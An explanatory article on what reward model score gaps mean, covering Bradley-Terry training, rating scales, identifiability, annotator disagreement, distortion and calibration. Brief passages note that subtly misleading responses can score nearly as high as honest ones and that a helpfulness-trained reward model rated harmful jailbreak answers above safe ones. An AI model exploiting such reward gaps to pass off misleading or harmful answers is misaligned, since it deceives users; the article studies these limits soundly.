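# What a difference in reward model score means

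## Reward scores, judge ratings and kinds of scale

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher when the response is better. Developers use these scores to train language models, filter data and pick one answer out of many. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to the same question scores of 3.1 and 1.1. The first answer seems better, but the meaning of the 2.0 difference, called the score gap, is much less obvious. It might mean that most people would pick the first answer, or that the first answer is better by some definite amount. Or the scores might only rank the two answers, in which case a gap of 2.0 means no more than a gap of 0.2. The right interpretation depends on how the model produces its scores.

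### Scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from people's choices. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer, and developers collect thousands of these choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained on 6,766 such pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A reward model is usually an ordinary language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual replacement as a small linear layer that reads the internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number.

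The annotators only gave choices, so the training data doesn't include a correct value for that number. Training therefore needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A player of strength 3 therefore has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1.

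Reward models use the logarithm of strength as the score, written r. The rule then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. Solving for the gap gives ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of the preference, so a Bradley-Terry gap is measured in log-odds. The predicted probability depends only on the gap. Scores of 103.1 and 101.1 therefore give the same predicted probability as scores of 3.1 and 1.1.

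| Score gap | Odds for the higher-scoring response | Predicted preference for it | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If the scores of 3.1 and 1.1 come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the model predicts that about 88 people in 100 would choose the higher-scoring answer. This probability rises more slowly as the gap between scores grows. Going from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 adds about one.

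The last two columns of the table show what training acts on. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. A big gap in the right direction adds almost nothing to the loss, but a big gap in the wrong direction adds a lot, so the model does badly if it spreads scores far apart on pairs where people disagree. Roitman (2026) differentiates the loss in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* and shows that each choice pushes on the gap in proportion to one minus the probability of that choice. If 100 people judge the same pair and 88 choose answer A, then at a gap of 2 each of those 88 choices pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.12, and each of the other 12 pushes it narrower with a force of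 0.88. Both sides total about 10.6, so the gap stays at 2, and this balance is why a trained gap can represent a share of people.

Real data sets rarely have 100 judgements of one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that annotators typically compare a given response with another only once. They contrast this with public leaderboards that use the same formula to rank whole language models, where 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. A leaderboard can estimate one number per model directly, but a reward model has to learn a function from text to score. It estimates how people would split over one pair from their choices on similar pairs.

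Sun and colleagues also spell out what the formula assumes about the annotators. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response with the higher total, and the differences in bias follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, 88% is the share of annotators who would prefer the higher-scoring response. The same formula, with the same score gap, also follows if the true values are fixed but the comparison itself is noisy, so that one person might choose differently on another day.

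### Scores from ratings

Some developers train reward models on ratings instead of comparisons. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, annotators also rated the helpfulness of each response by itself on a five-point scale, coded from 0 to 4. Training a regression reward model on these ratings minimizes the squared difference between the model's predicted rating and the human rating.

If the scores of 3.1 and 1.1 come from a model of this kind, annotators would probably rate the first answer about 3 and the second about 1. Each score here has a meaning of its own, so adding 100 to both would make the predicted ratings wrong. The gap is two points on the rating scale, and no formula converts that into the share of people who would prefer one answer to the other.

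Wang and colleagues had both helpfulness ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses, and the difference in ratings correlated with the preferences at 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two responses can both deserve a 3 even though people would clearly prefer one. A near-zero gap between two scores from a regression reward model is therefore weak evidence that people would be indifferent.

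A reward model's output does not show how the model was trained. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, a public reward model from 2024, combines regression on ratings with Bradley-Terry training, and it returns one decimal number like all the others. NVIDIA warns in the model's documentation that a higher score means higher quality only when the responses being compared are to the same prompt.

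A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate or compare responses. Some judges only pick the better response or declare a tie, as with the prompt that Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Others give a number. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, told a judge to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and reply with a single digit.

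Before a judge writes its digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit, and the usual practice is to keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 for one response, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for another. Both responses get a 4, so the gap between them is zero. Narayanan instead averaged the digits, weighted by their probabilities, which would give these responses 3.6 and 4.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the same average and traces many of the inconsistencies in judges' scores to the information lost by keeping a single digit.

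Even the averaged number has no built-in link to human choices, because researchers don't usually fit the judge's ratings to human comparisons. The number also depends on the rating scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), the same judge scored identical responses on several numerical scales. After all scores were converted to a range of 0 to 100, the average on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, was 4.4 points lower with a scale from 0 to 1 than with a five-point scale.

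### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before anyone scored chatbots, when they asked what arithmetic made sense on numbers for loudness or intelligence. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gave the answer that most fields still use. It sorted scales by how much the numbers can be changed and still represent what was measured.

A foot race illustrates three of these scales. The runners' places (1st, 2nd, 3rd) form an ordinal scale, which shows only their order. The runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. The clock times at which the runners cross the line, say 10:42 and 10:44, form an interval scale. Two minutes is the same amount of time anywhere on the clock, but midnight is an arbitrary zero, so 10:00 is not twice 5:00 in any useful sense. The time each runner took from the starting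 gun is on a ratio scale. Zero on this scale means no time has passed, so 40 minutes is twice as long as 20.

| Scale | Changes that leave its information intact | Statements that survive those changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order, such as squaring positive numbers | A is above B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in Celsius to Fahrenheit | The difference between A and B is twice that between C and D |
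| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number, as in inches to centimetres | A is twice B |

People can read too much into a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses the example of 60 degrees Celsius, which is not twice as hot as 30. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86.

The digits on a rating form are evenly spaced, which makes it look like an interval scale, but that doesn't show the opinions are evenly spaced. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) points out that we do not know whether "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from "neutral". The same problem applies to a judge's scores and to the ratings used to train a regression reward model. Squared error penalizes a miss from 0 to 1 as heavily as a miss from 3 to 4, so training treats the steps as equal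 without checking that they are. Stevens wrote that, strictly, nobody should compute means and standard deviations on an ordinal scale, but that researchers do it and often get useful results. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps are.

Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the predictions unchanged, as on an interval scale, but doubling every score turns the gap of 2 into a gap of 4 and the prediction of 88% into 98%. Celsius degrees can be converted to Fahrenheit with no loss, but log-odds cannot change their unit and still give the right probabilities. Squaring the scores distorts the prediction even more, because 3.1 and 1.1 become 9.61 and 1.21, and the prediction rises above 99.9%. The order is still correct in all of these cases. As a scale of log-odds, the Bradley-Terry score has equal intervals by construction, provided that the model fits people's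 choices. The formula does not establish whether equal steps in log-odds are also equal steps in quality.

### Two ways of using a score

How much of this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses, and training adjusts it to increase its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a weight called beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the two models distribute probability over responses. A smaller beta allows the model to drift further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain the training as of 2026.

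Best-of-n is a simpler method, in which the developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score to show to a user or use as training data. Papers on language models often call this rejection sampling, as *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* notes, although statisticians use that name for a different method.

Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, or squaring them all if they are positive, doesn't change which response is picked. KL-regularized training weighs reward against a KL penalty, so the size of the gaps between scores also matters. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, the coefficient on the penalty.

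### Three questions about a gap

It helps to keep apart three things that a score gap might get right.

Common tests of reward models check whether the scores put responses in the right order. RewardBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better response higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to get the order right, which is correct for best-of-n.

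A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities of preference match the observed frequencies. Suppose that 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that scores A 1 point higher than B predicts this share correctly. A model that scores A 4 points higher also ranks the answers correctly, but it predicts that nearly everyone prefers A. RewardBench would mark both models correct on this pair because it checks only which answer scores higher.

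A calibrated gap in reward score reflects how many people prefer one response to another, which can differ from how much better they find it. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one has a typo in its opening line. Nearly everyone picks the clean one, and the calibrated gap might be 4. Now suppose two answers differ in the dose of a drug, and one dose is dangerous but many readers don't know it. If 73% choose the safe answer, the calibrated gap is 1. Both gaps match people's choices, but the typo gets the larger gap even though the dangerous dose is the worse mistake.

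## What comparison data determine about a score gap

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from choices between pairs of responses. Suppose every response has a utility, a number for how good people find it. Even an unlimited number of choices would not fully determine the scores, because different utilities can lead people to make the same choices.

### Each prompt has its own zero

The training loss depends on scores only through the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Take any reward model r and add an amount c(x) to all of its scores for prompt x, where c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. The gap between responses A and B becomes:

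(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss, because the offset cancels when two scores for the same prompt are subtracted. Zhao (2026) proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3.1 and 1.1, while two answers to a legal question score −4 and −7. The training data support the ranking within each pair but not the claim that the cooking answers are better than the legal ones, because adding 10 to both legal scores would fit people's choices equally well.

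Sports rankings also leave a constant arbitrary, but only one for the whole league. Fang and colleagues describe two common ways to set it, making all the scores sum to zero or giving one chosen competitor a score of zero. One constant is enough because the matches link the teams. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, states exactly what links are needed. A chain of wins must lead from any competitor to any other, which means that the comparisons form a strongly connected graph.

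In preference data for reward models, annotators typically compare each response only once, so no comparisons link one pair of responses to another. A neural network still gives every response a score because it uses the same weights for all of them, and training produces some offset for each prompt, shared by the scores of all its responses. The annotators' choices don't determine that offset, so its size in practice has to be measured.

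### The unit comes from the noise

Comparisons also leave the unit of utility open. Suppose people compare two utilities with some random error, and let s be the size of that error:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((u(A) − u(B)) / s))

When s is large, people often pick the response with the lower utility. The Bradley-Terry formula does not include s. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model of noisy choice, partly by assuming that s equals 1. Training can only match the predicted probabilities to people's choices, so the score gap the reward model learns is the utility gap divided by s.

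| Utility gap | Noise scale s | Share who choose the better response | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 98% | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 62% | 0.5 |

Sun and colleagues remark that the utilities can absorb this constant. That is harmless when s is the same for every comparison, since all the gaps then scale by the same factor, but it matters when s varies. Suppose careful experts label one data set and hurried crowd workers label another, and both groups have the same opinions about quality. A reward model trained on the experts' choices will have larger gaps than one trained on the crowd workers'. The same can happen within one data set if people judge code more reliably than poetry. A gap of 2 between two programs and a gap of 0.5 between two poems could then represent the same difference in utility.

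Having the reward model learn the noise as well does not solve this by itself. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives every response both an average utility and a spread, and proves that comparisons can't determine their common scale. If all the averages and spreads double, people's choices stay the same. The paper fixes the scale by adding two anchors, which are the probabilities that a response's utility exceeds each of two thresholds.

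Even the ratio between two gaps depends on an assumption about noise. Thurstone's model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry, uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Suppose 88% of people prefer A to B, and 98.2% prefer C to D. The Bradley-Terry gaps are 2 and 4, a ratio of 2. With standard normal noise, the gaps are 1.18 and 2.10, a ratio of about 1.8. Sun and colleagues justify the logistic version by its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. Those are decent reasons for using it, but they don't show that a step from 2 to 4 is the same amount of utility as a step from 0 to 2.

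### Close calls and hidden differences

Noise can also differ between two pairs of responses to the same prompt. An answer in broken English is easy to mark down, while an answer with a subtle factual error may take half an hour to catch. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by giving each pair its own attention multiplier:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (u(A) − u(B))

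The utilities here are those a person would reach after considering everything relevant. The default covers habits such as favouring the first response or one in a familiar format. Attention plays the role of 1/s.

If the default is zero, choices determine only the product of attention and the utility gap. A utility gap of 0.5 with attention of 1 gives log-odds of 0.5, so 62% of people choose the better response. A utility gap of 5 with attention of 0.1 gives the same 62%. A reward model will learn a score gap of 0.5 in both cases, and more choices of the same kind won't distinguish them. This is a safety concern because a response that misleads in a way few people notice can score nearly the same as an honest one.

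When attention is equal across all pairs, it only changes the unit. Uneven attention can do more damage, and Xing gives an example with three responses whose utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At one of the noise levels the paper considers, the numbers are these:

| Pair | Utility gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share who choose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
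| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But no three scores can reproduce these log-odds, because the gap from A to C has to equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Those two gaps sum to 2.4, but the observed log-odds for A over C are 0.4. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and 60% of people prefer it to B.

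Xing also looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could represent it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. Using one score per model loses roughly 0.001 bits of information per vote, after correcting for sampling noise. The votes also come from many users and prompts, and Xing acknowledges that mixing them can create cycles even if attention plays no role. The data are therefore evidence that the Bradley-Terry model does not fit perfectly, but much weaker evidence that attention is the reason.

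### Large gaps are poorly measured

If we set these problems aside and assume the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the fitted gap is ln(9/1), or 2.2, when 9 out of 10 people prefer A to B. It is ln(99/1), or 4.6, when 99 out of 100 prefer A. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always lowers the loss a little more. Raising the gap from 5 to 10, for example, lowers the loss on each choice from 0.007 to 0.00005.

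Labels in preference data are usually unanimous because most pairs get only one judgement. For these pairs, something other than the label has to stop the score gap from growing.

Regularization can determine the gap by adding a penalty for large scores to the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) includes a penalty on squared scores in its theory because the Bradley-Terry loss alone may have no minimum. For a single pair with unanimous labels, its formula gives a gap of about 2.1 when the penalty weight is 0.1, 3.9 when it is 0.01 and 5.8 when it is 0.001, so the same labels produce different gaps depending on the penalty the developer chooses.

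The length of training has a similar effect. Once a gap is large, each training step widens it very little. If training adjusted only this gap, in small steps, the gap would grow with the logarithm of the training time, and training ten times longer would add about 2.3. A gap may therefore be 7 rather than 5 only because training ran longer.

A real network can't adjust each gap separately, which usually keeps the gaps reasonable. Suppose the network treats 100 pairs as alike, and annotators chose the more detailed answer in 90 of them. The network fits these choices best by giving all 100 pairs a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the more detailed answer. That gap reflects real disagreement across pairs that the network treats as alike. A network that could tell the 10 exceptions from the other 90 would give all 100 pairs larger gaps, each in favour of the answer annotators chose.

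How fast a gap grows also depends on how much the network's internal representations of the two responses differ. The network's last layer turns each representation into a score, and *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update to this layer is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two representations. Two programs that differ by a single bug may have almost the same representation, so their pair gets a small update even if the model ranks them wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, so their pair gets a larger update for the same error.

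To test this, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors and found that the updates still increased with distance. They then divided each pair's contribution to the loss by its distance, relative to a running average. For a reward model built on a small Gemma model, this raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 75.4% to 80.7% and average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.6%. These accuracies measure only whether the scores are in the right order. But if the updates depend on distance, the gaps at the end of a limited training run probably also depend on it, even though annotators did not judge distance.

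More judgements per pair would help, but large gaps would still be the hardest to measure. The table shows how much the fitted gap changes with the share of people choosing A, and the approximate standard error if 100 people judge the pair.

| Share choosing A | Fitted gap | Increase in the gap if the share rises by one point | Standard error with 100 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
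| 75% | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 4.60 | No finite value | 1.0 |

If 99% of the population prefers A, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody who prefers B. Such a sample would put no upper limit on the score gap.

### Convergence, and whether order is enough

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the score gaps of a Bradley-Terry reward model converge to the true utility gaps across most of the space of prompts and responses. The scores themselves converge up to an additive constant.

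The proof assumes that people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with noise of scale 1. It also assumes that a fixed representation of each prompt and response is available, that utility is a smooth function of it, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Finally, the data can't contain too many pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, because large gaps are harder to estimate accurately. In the proof, the error in a gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability p divided by p(1 − p), so the same error in probability produces about 25 times as much error in the gap at 99% as at 50%. Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

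The theorem shows that Bradley-Terry training has the right target when its assumptions hold. It provides little information about a particular reward model trained on one noisy label per pair, especially since developers usually train the representation along with the rest of the network.

Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough for picking the best response. Their argument relies on a property called order consistency, which a reward model has if it ranks every pair of responses as the true utilities do. Any increasing function of the true utility has this property, including one that widens some gaps and narrows others.

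This allows simpler training methods. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and used the classifier's log-odds as the score. The gap between two such scores doesn't give the log-odds that one response beats the other, because the classifier's input doesn't include the competing response.

They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model labeled the data in place of annotators, with noise added to make between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and were more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when less than 10% of the labels were wrong.

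The experiment supports the argument for best-of-n, but a reward model with badly distorted score gaps would have done just as well in this test. The argument doesn't apply to KL-regularized training, where the size of the gaps matters.

### Pooling people who disagree

So far each response has had one true utility, and people have differed only through noise. Real annotators want different things. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B to A by 4 units. Let each person choose according to their own Bradley-Terry model with s equal to 1. Someone in the majority picks A 73.1% of the time, and someone in the minority picks A 1.8% of the time. The share of comparisons that A wins is:

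0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7%

A reward model trained on these choices gives A a score about 0.07 higher than B. The average utility gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so on average people are better off with B. The score gap has the wrong sign, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the sign.

This happens because choice rates barely change once a preference is strong. The people in the minority already pick B 98.2% of the time. If they preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, they would pick it essentially every time, and A would still win 51.2% of comparisons, but the average utility gap would fall from −0.5 to −11.3. A pooled gap mixes the number of people on each side with how strongly they feel, and it barely reflects differences among strong preferences.

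Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. In their example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Low-income students then lose information they badly need, while the majority gains only slightly.

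Their main theorem is that a reward model in this situation learns to rank responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating each of the others. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. It explains the reversal in Xing's example, where A wins 60% of its comparisons against each opponent, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C. B's average is 64%, so B ranks first. The gap between two responses therefore depends on which other responses are in the data, and A would rank first if C were removed.

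Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is the average of its percentiles across people, where each person's percentile comes from ranking all the responses by that person's own utility. A person's worst available response therefore ranks at the bottom whether they find it annoying or disastrous. The researchers point out that this can be a good thing, since giving full weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

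The Borda count and the average utility agree on the order of responses if each person's departures from the average utility are random, independent across responses and drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. A reward model then ranks responses by average utility. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but opinions about the Pell Grant don't, because they differ far more than opinions about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when the data don't record the hidden context, no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average utilities, however many comparisons it gets.

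They tested a real case of hidden context with a data set from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful response in the other. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The sign of the gap therefore depended on how the developers mixed data collected under two instructions that were not in the reward model's input.

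### How much average utility pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the lost utility with a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility a training method reaches, for the population of users that makes the ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

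They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, and that all users share the same noise scale s. The number of comparisons is unlimited. If each user makes only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable for every training method. With k = 1/s and a large number of possible responses, no method can guarantee better than:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

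An example with k = 5 shows why. Suppose about 20% of users give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. A user in the first group almost always picks A, a user in the second group picks it 38% of the time, and overall A wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly among themselves, so no method can single out A from the comparison data. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

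The next table applies the bound to three noise levels. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) here means fitting one Bradley-Terry reward model to everyone's choices, then training a language model to maximize its score. With no limit on drift from the reference policy, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable distortion.

| Noise scale s | How often a user with the largest possible utility gap picks the better response | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit |
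|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Distortion gets worse as people become more consistent, because noisy choices carry more information about intensity. In the example with 70% and 30%, raising s from 1 to 4 brings both groups closer to the middle of the logistic curve, which is almost straight. B then wins 52.6% of comparisons, which agrees with average utility.

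RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the trained model close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where its distortion grows exponentially with k. People there mostly compare A or B with a third response, C, and rarely compare A with B. The scores of A and B therefore reflect how often each is preferred to C. A tiny minority that loves B is enough to put B's score above A's, even though A has far higher average utility. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents the trained model from producing it often, and training puts nearly all of the probability on B.

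RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are chosen together rather than independently. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and they don't show how much utility a typical training run loses. The exponential case also needs comparison pairs that look very different from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the pairs come from the reference policy itself.

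They also analyze Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without a KL limit. So part of RLHF's worst-case loss comes from reducing everyone's choices to one score per response, and the rest comes from the choices themselves.

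### What would restore average utility

Anonymous, single comparisons don't contain enough information to recover average utility. The most direct fix is to observe each person's utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict utilities by least squares converges to the average utility even when there is hidden context. People would have to report their utilities on a common scale, and there are several ways to try to elicit such reports.

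Another option is to collect many comparisons from each person and record who made them. Gölz and colleagues note that enough repeated comparisons from one set of utilities would recover those utilities up to a constant. In the example with 70% and 30%, separate reward models for the two groups would learn gaps of 1 and −4, and their weighted average is the correct −0.5. Fitting several Bradley-Terry models to unlabelled data is much harder, and Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". With one comparison per person, the data don't show which group each person belongs to.

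Separate models still depend on the noise being equal, because each person's gaps are measured in units of that person's own noise. The minority's gap of −4 could mean that they prefer B by 4 units and choose with s equal to 1, or that they prefer B by 1 unit and choose more consistently, with s equal to 0.25. In the second case the average utility gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.4, so A is the better response after all. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all users have the same noise scale. Without that assumption, even unlimited comparisons from every person would not determine the average utility gap.

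## Whether score gaps match how often people agree

Researchers can use comparison data to test whether a score gap correctly predicts how often people choose the higher-scoring response, but not to determine how much better that response is. If a gap of 2 predicts that 88% of people will choose the higher-scoring response, researchers can collect new choices and check whether about 88% of them favor it.

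### How a calibration test works

A single choice is almost no evidence for or against an 88% prediction. Researchers therefore put many pairs with similar score gaps into one bin and count how often annotators chose the higher-scoring response. In this made-up example, 1,000 pairs have one judgement each:

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted share choosing the higher-scoring response | Observed share | Difference |
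|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 1 | 300 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 2 | 200 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 4 | 100 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the differences and gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the pairs:

ECE = 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.7 percentage points

This reward model is overconfident, because people agree with it less often than its gaps imply. The observed shares match the logistic curve for gaps half as large, so dividing every score by 2 would bring the ECE close to zero. The model would still rank the responses in the same order, so its accuracy would stay at about 64%.

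Tests usually sort pairs into ten bins by predicted probability. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful. A model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair, and its ECE on the swapped data would be zero. On a small test set, even a perfectly calibrated model would seem to have some error. If a bin has 100 pairs and the correct prediction is 75%, the observed share will typically differ from 75% by 3 or 4 points through chance.

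Agreement can also vary widely between pairs in the same bin. Suppose people are unanimous about half of the pairs in a bin and evenly split on the other half. A reward model that ranks the unanimous pairs correctly and gives every pair a gap of 1.1 predicts 75% agreement, which matches the average for the bin. The model passes the test even though no pair has 75% agreement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for this problem in two data sets where three to five people had judged each pair. Annotators had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in one data set and 24% in the other. Most of these conflicts came from differences in taste, such as preferred answer length, or from unclear prompts, rather than from annotators' mistakes.

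The reward models mostly failed to distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public Bradley-Terry model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84% when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. The average was still 76% when most annotators had called the pair a tie, where a good prediction would be close to 50%. A regression model's average gap was 1.57 rating points on pairs annotators agreed on and 1.34 on pairs where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. A calibrated gap can therefore match average agreement over many pairs but still be a poor guide to agreement on any one of them.

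### Tests on held-out choices

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published an early calibration test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They held back 35% of their comparisons and plotted accuracy against score gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the gaps implied.

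This is good evidence that Bradley-Terry training can produce calibrated gaps. However, Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons where annotators reported the weakest preferences, and people would probably agree less often on a sample that included them. For the remaining pairs, the researchers ignored the ratings of preference strength and counted every choice equally. The test therefore can't show whether larger gaps went with stronger preferences, though the ratings could have helped to check this.

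Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used score gaps to measure what they call preference strength. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, changing only the order of the training examples, and averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

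The researchers then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs, which they sorted by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original annotators on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the largest gaps and 54.4% of those with gaps near zero. In the group with the most negative gaps, it agreed on only 16.4%, mostly preferring the response that the reward models scored higher on average. Average gaps therefore seem to be a good way to find labels that may be wrong.

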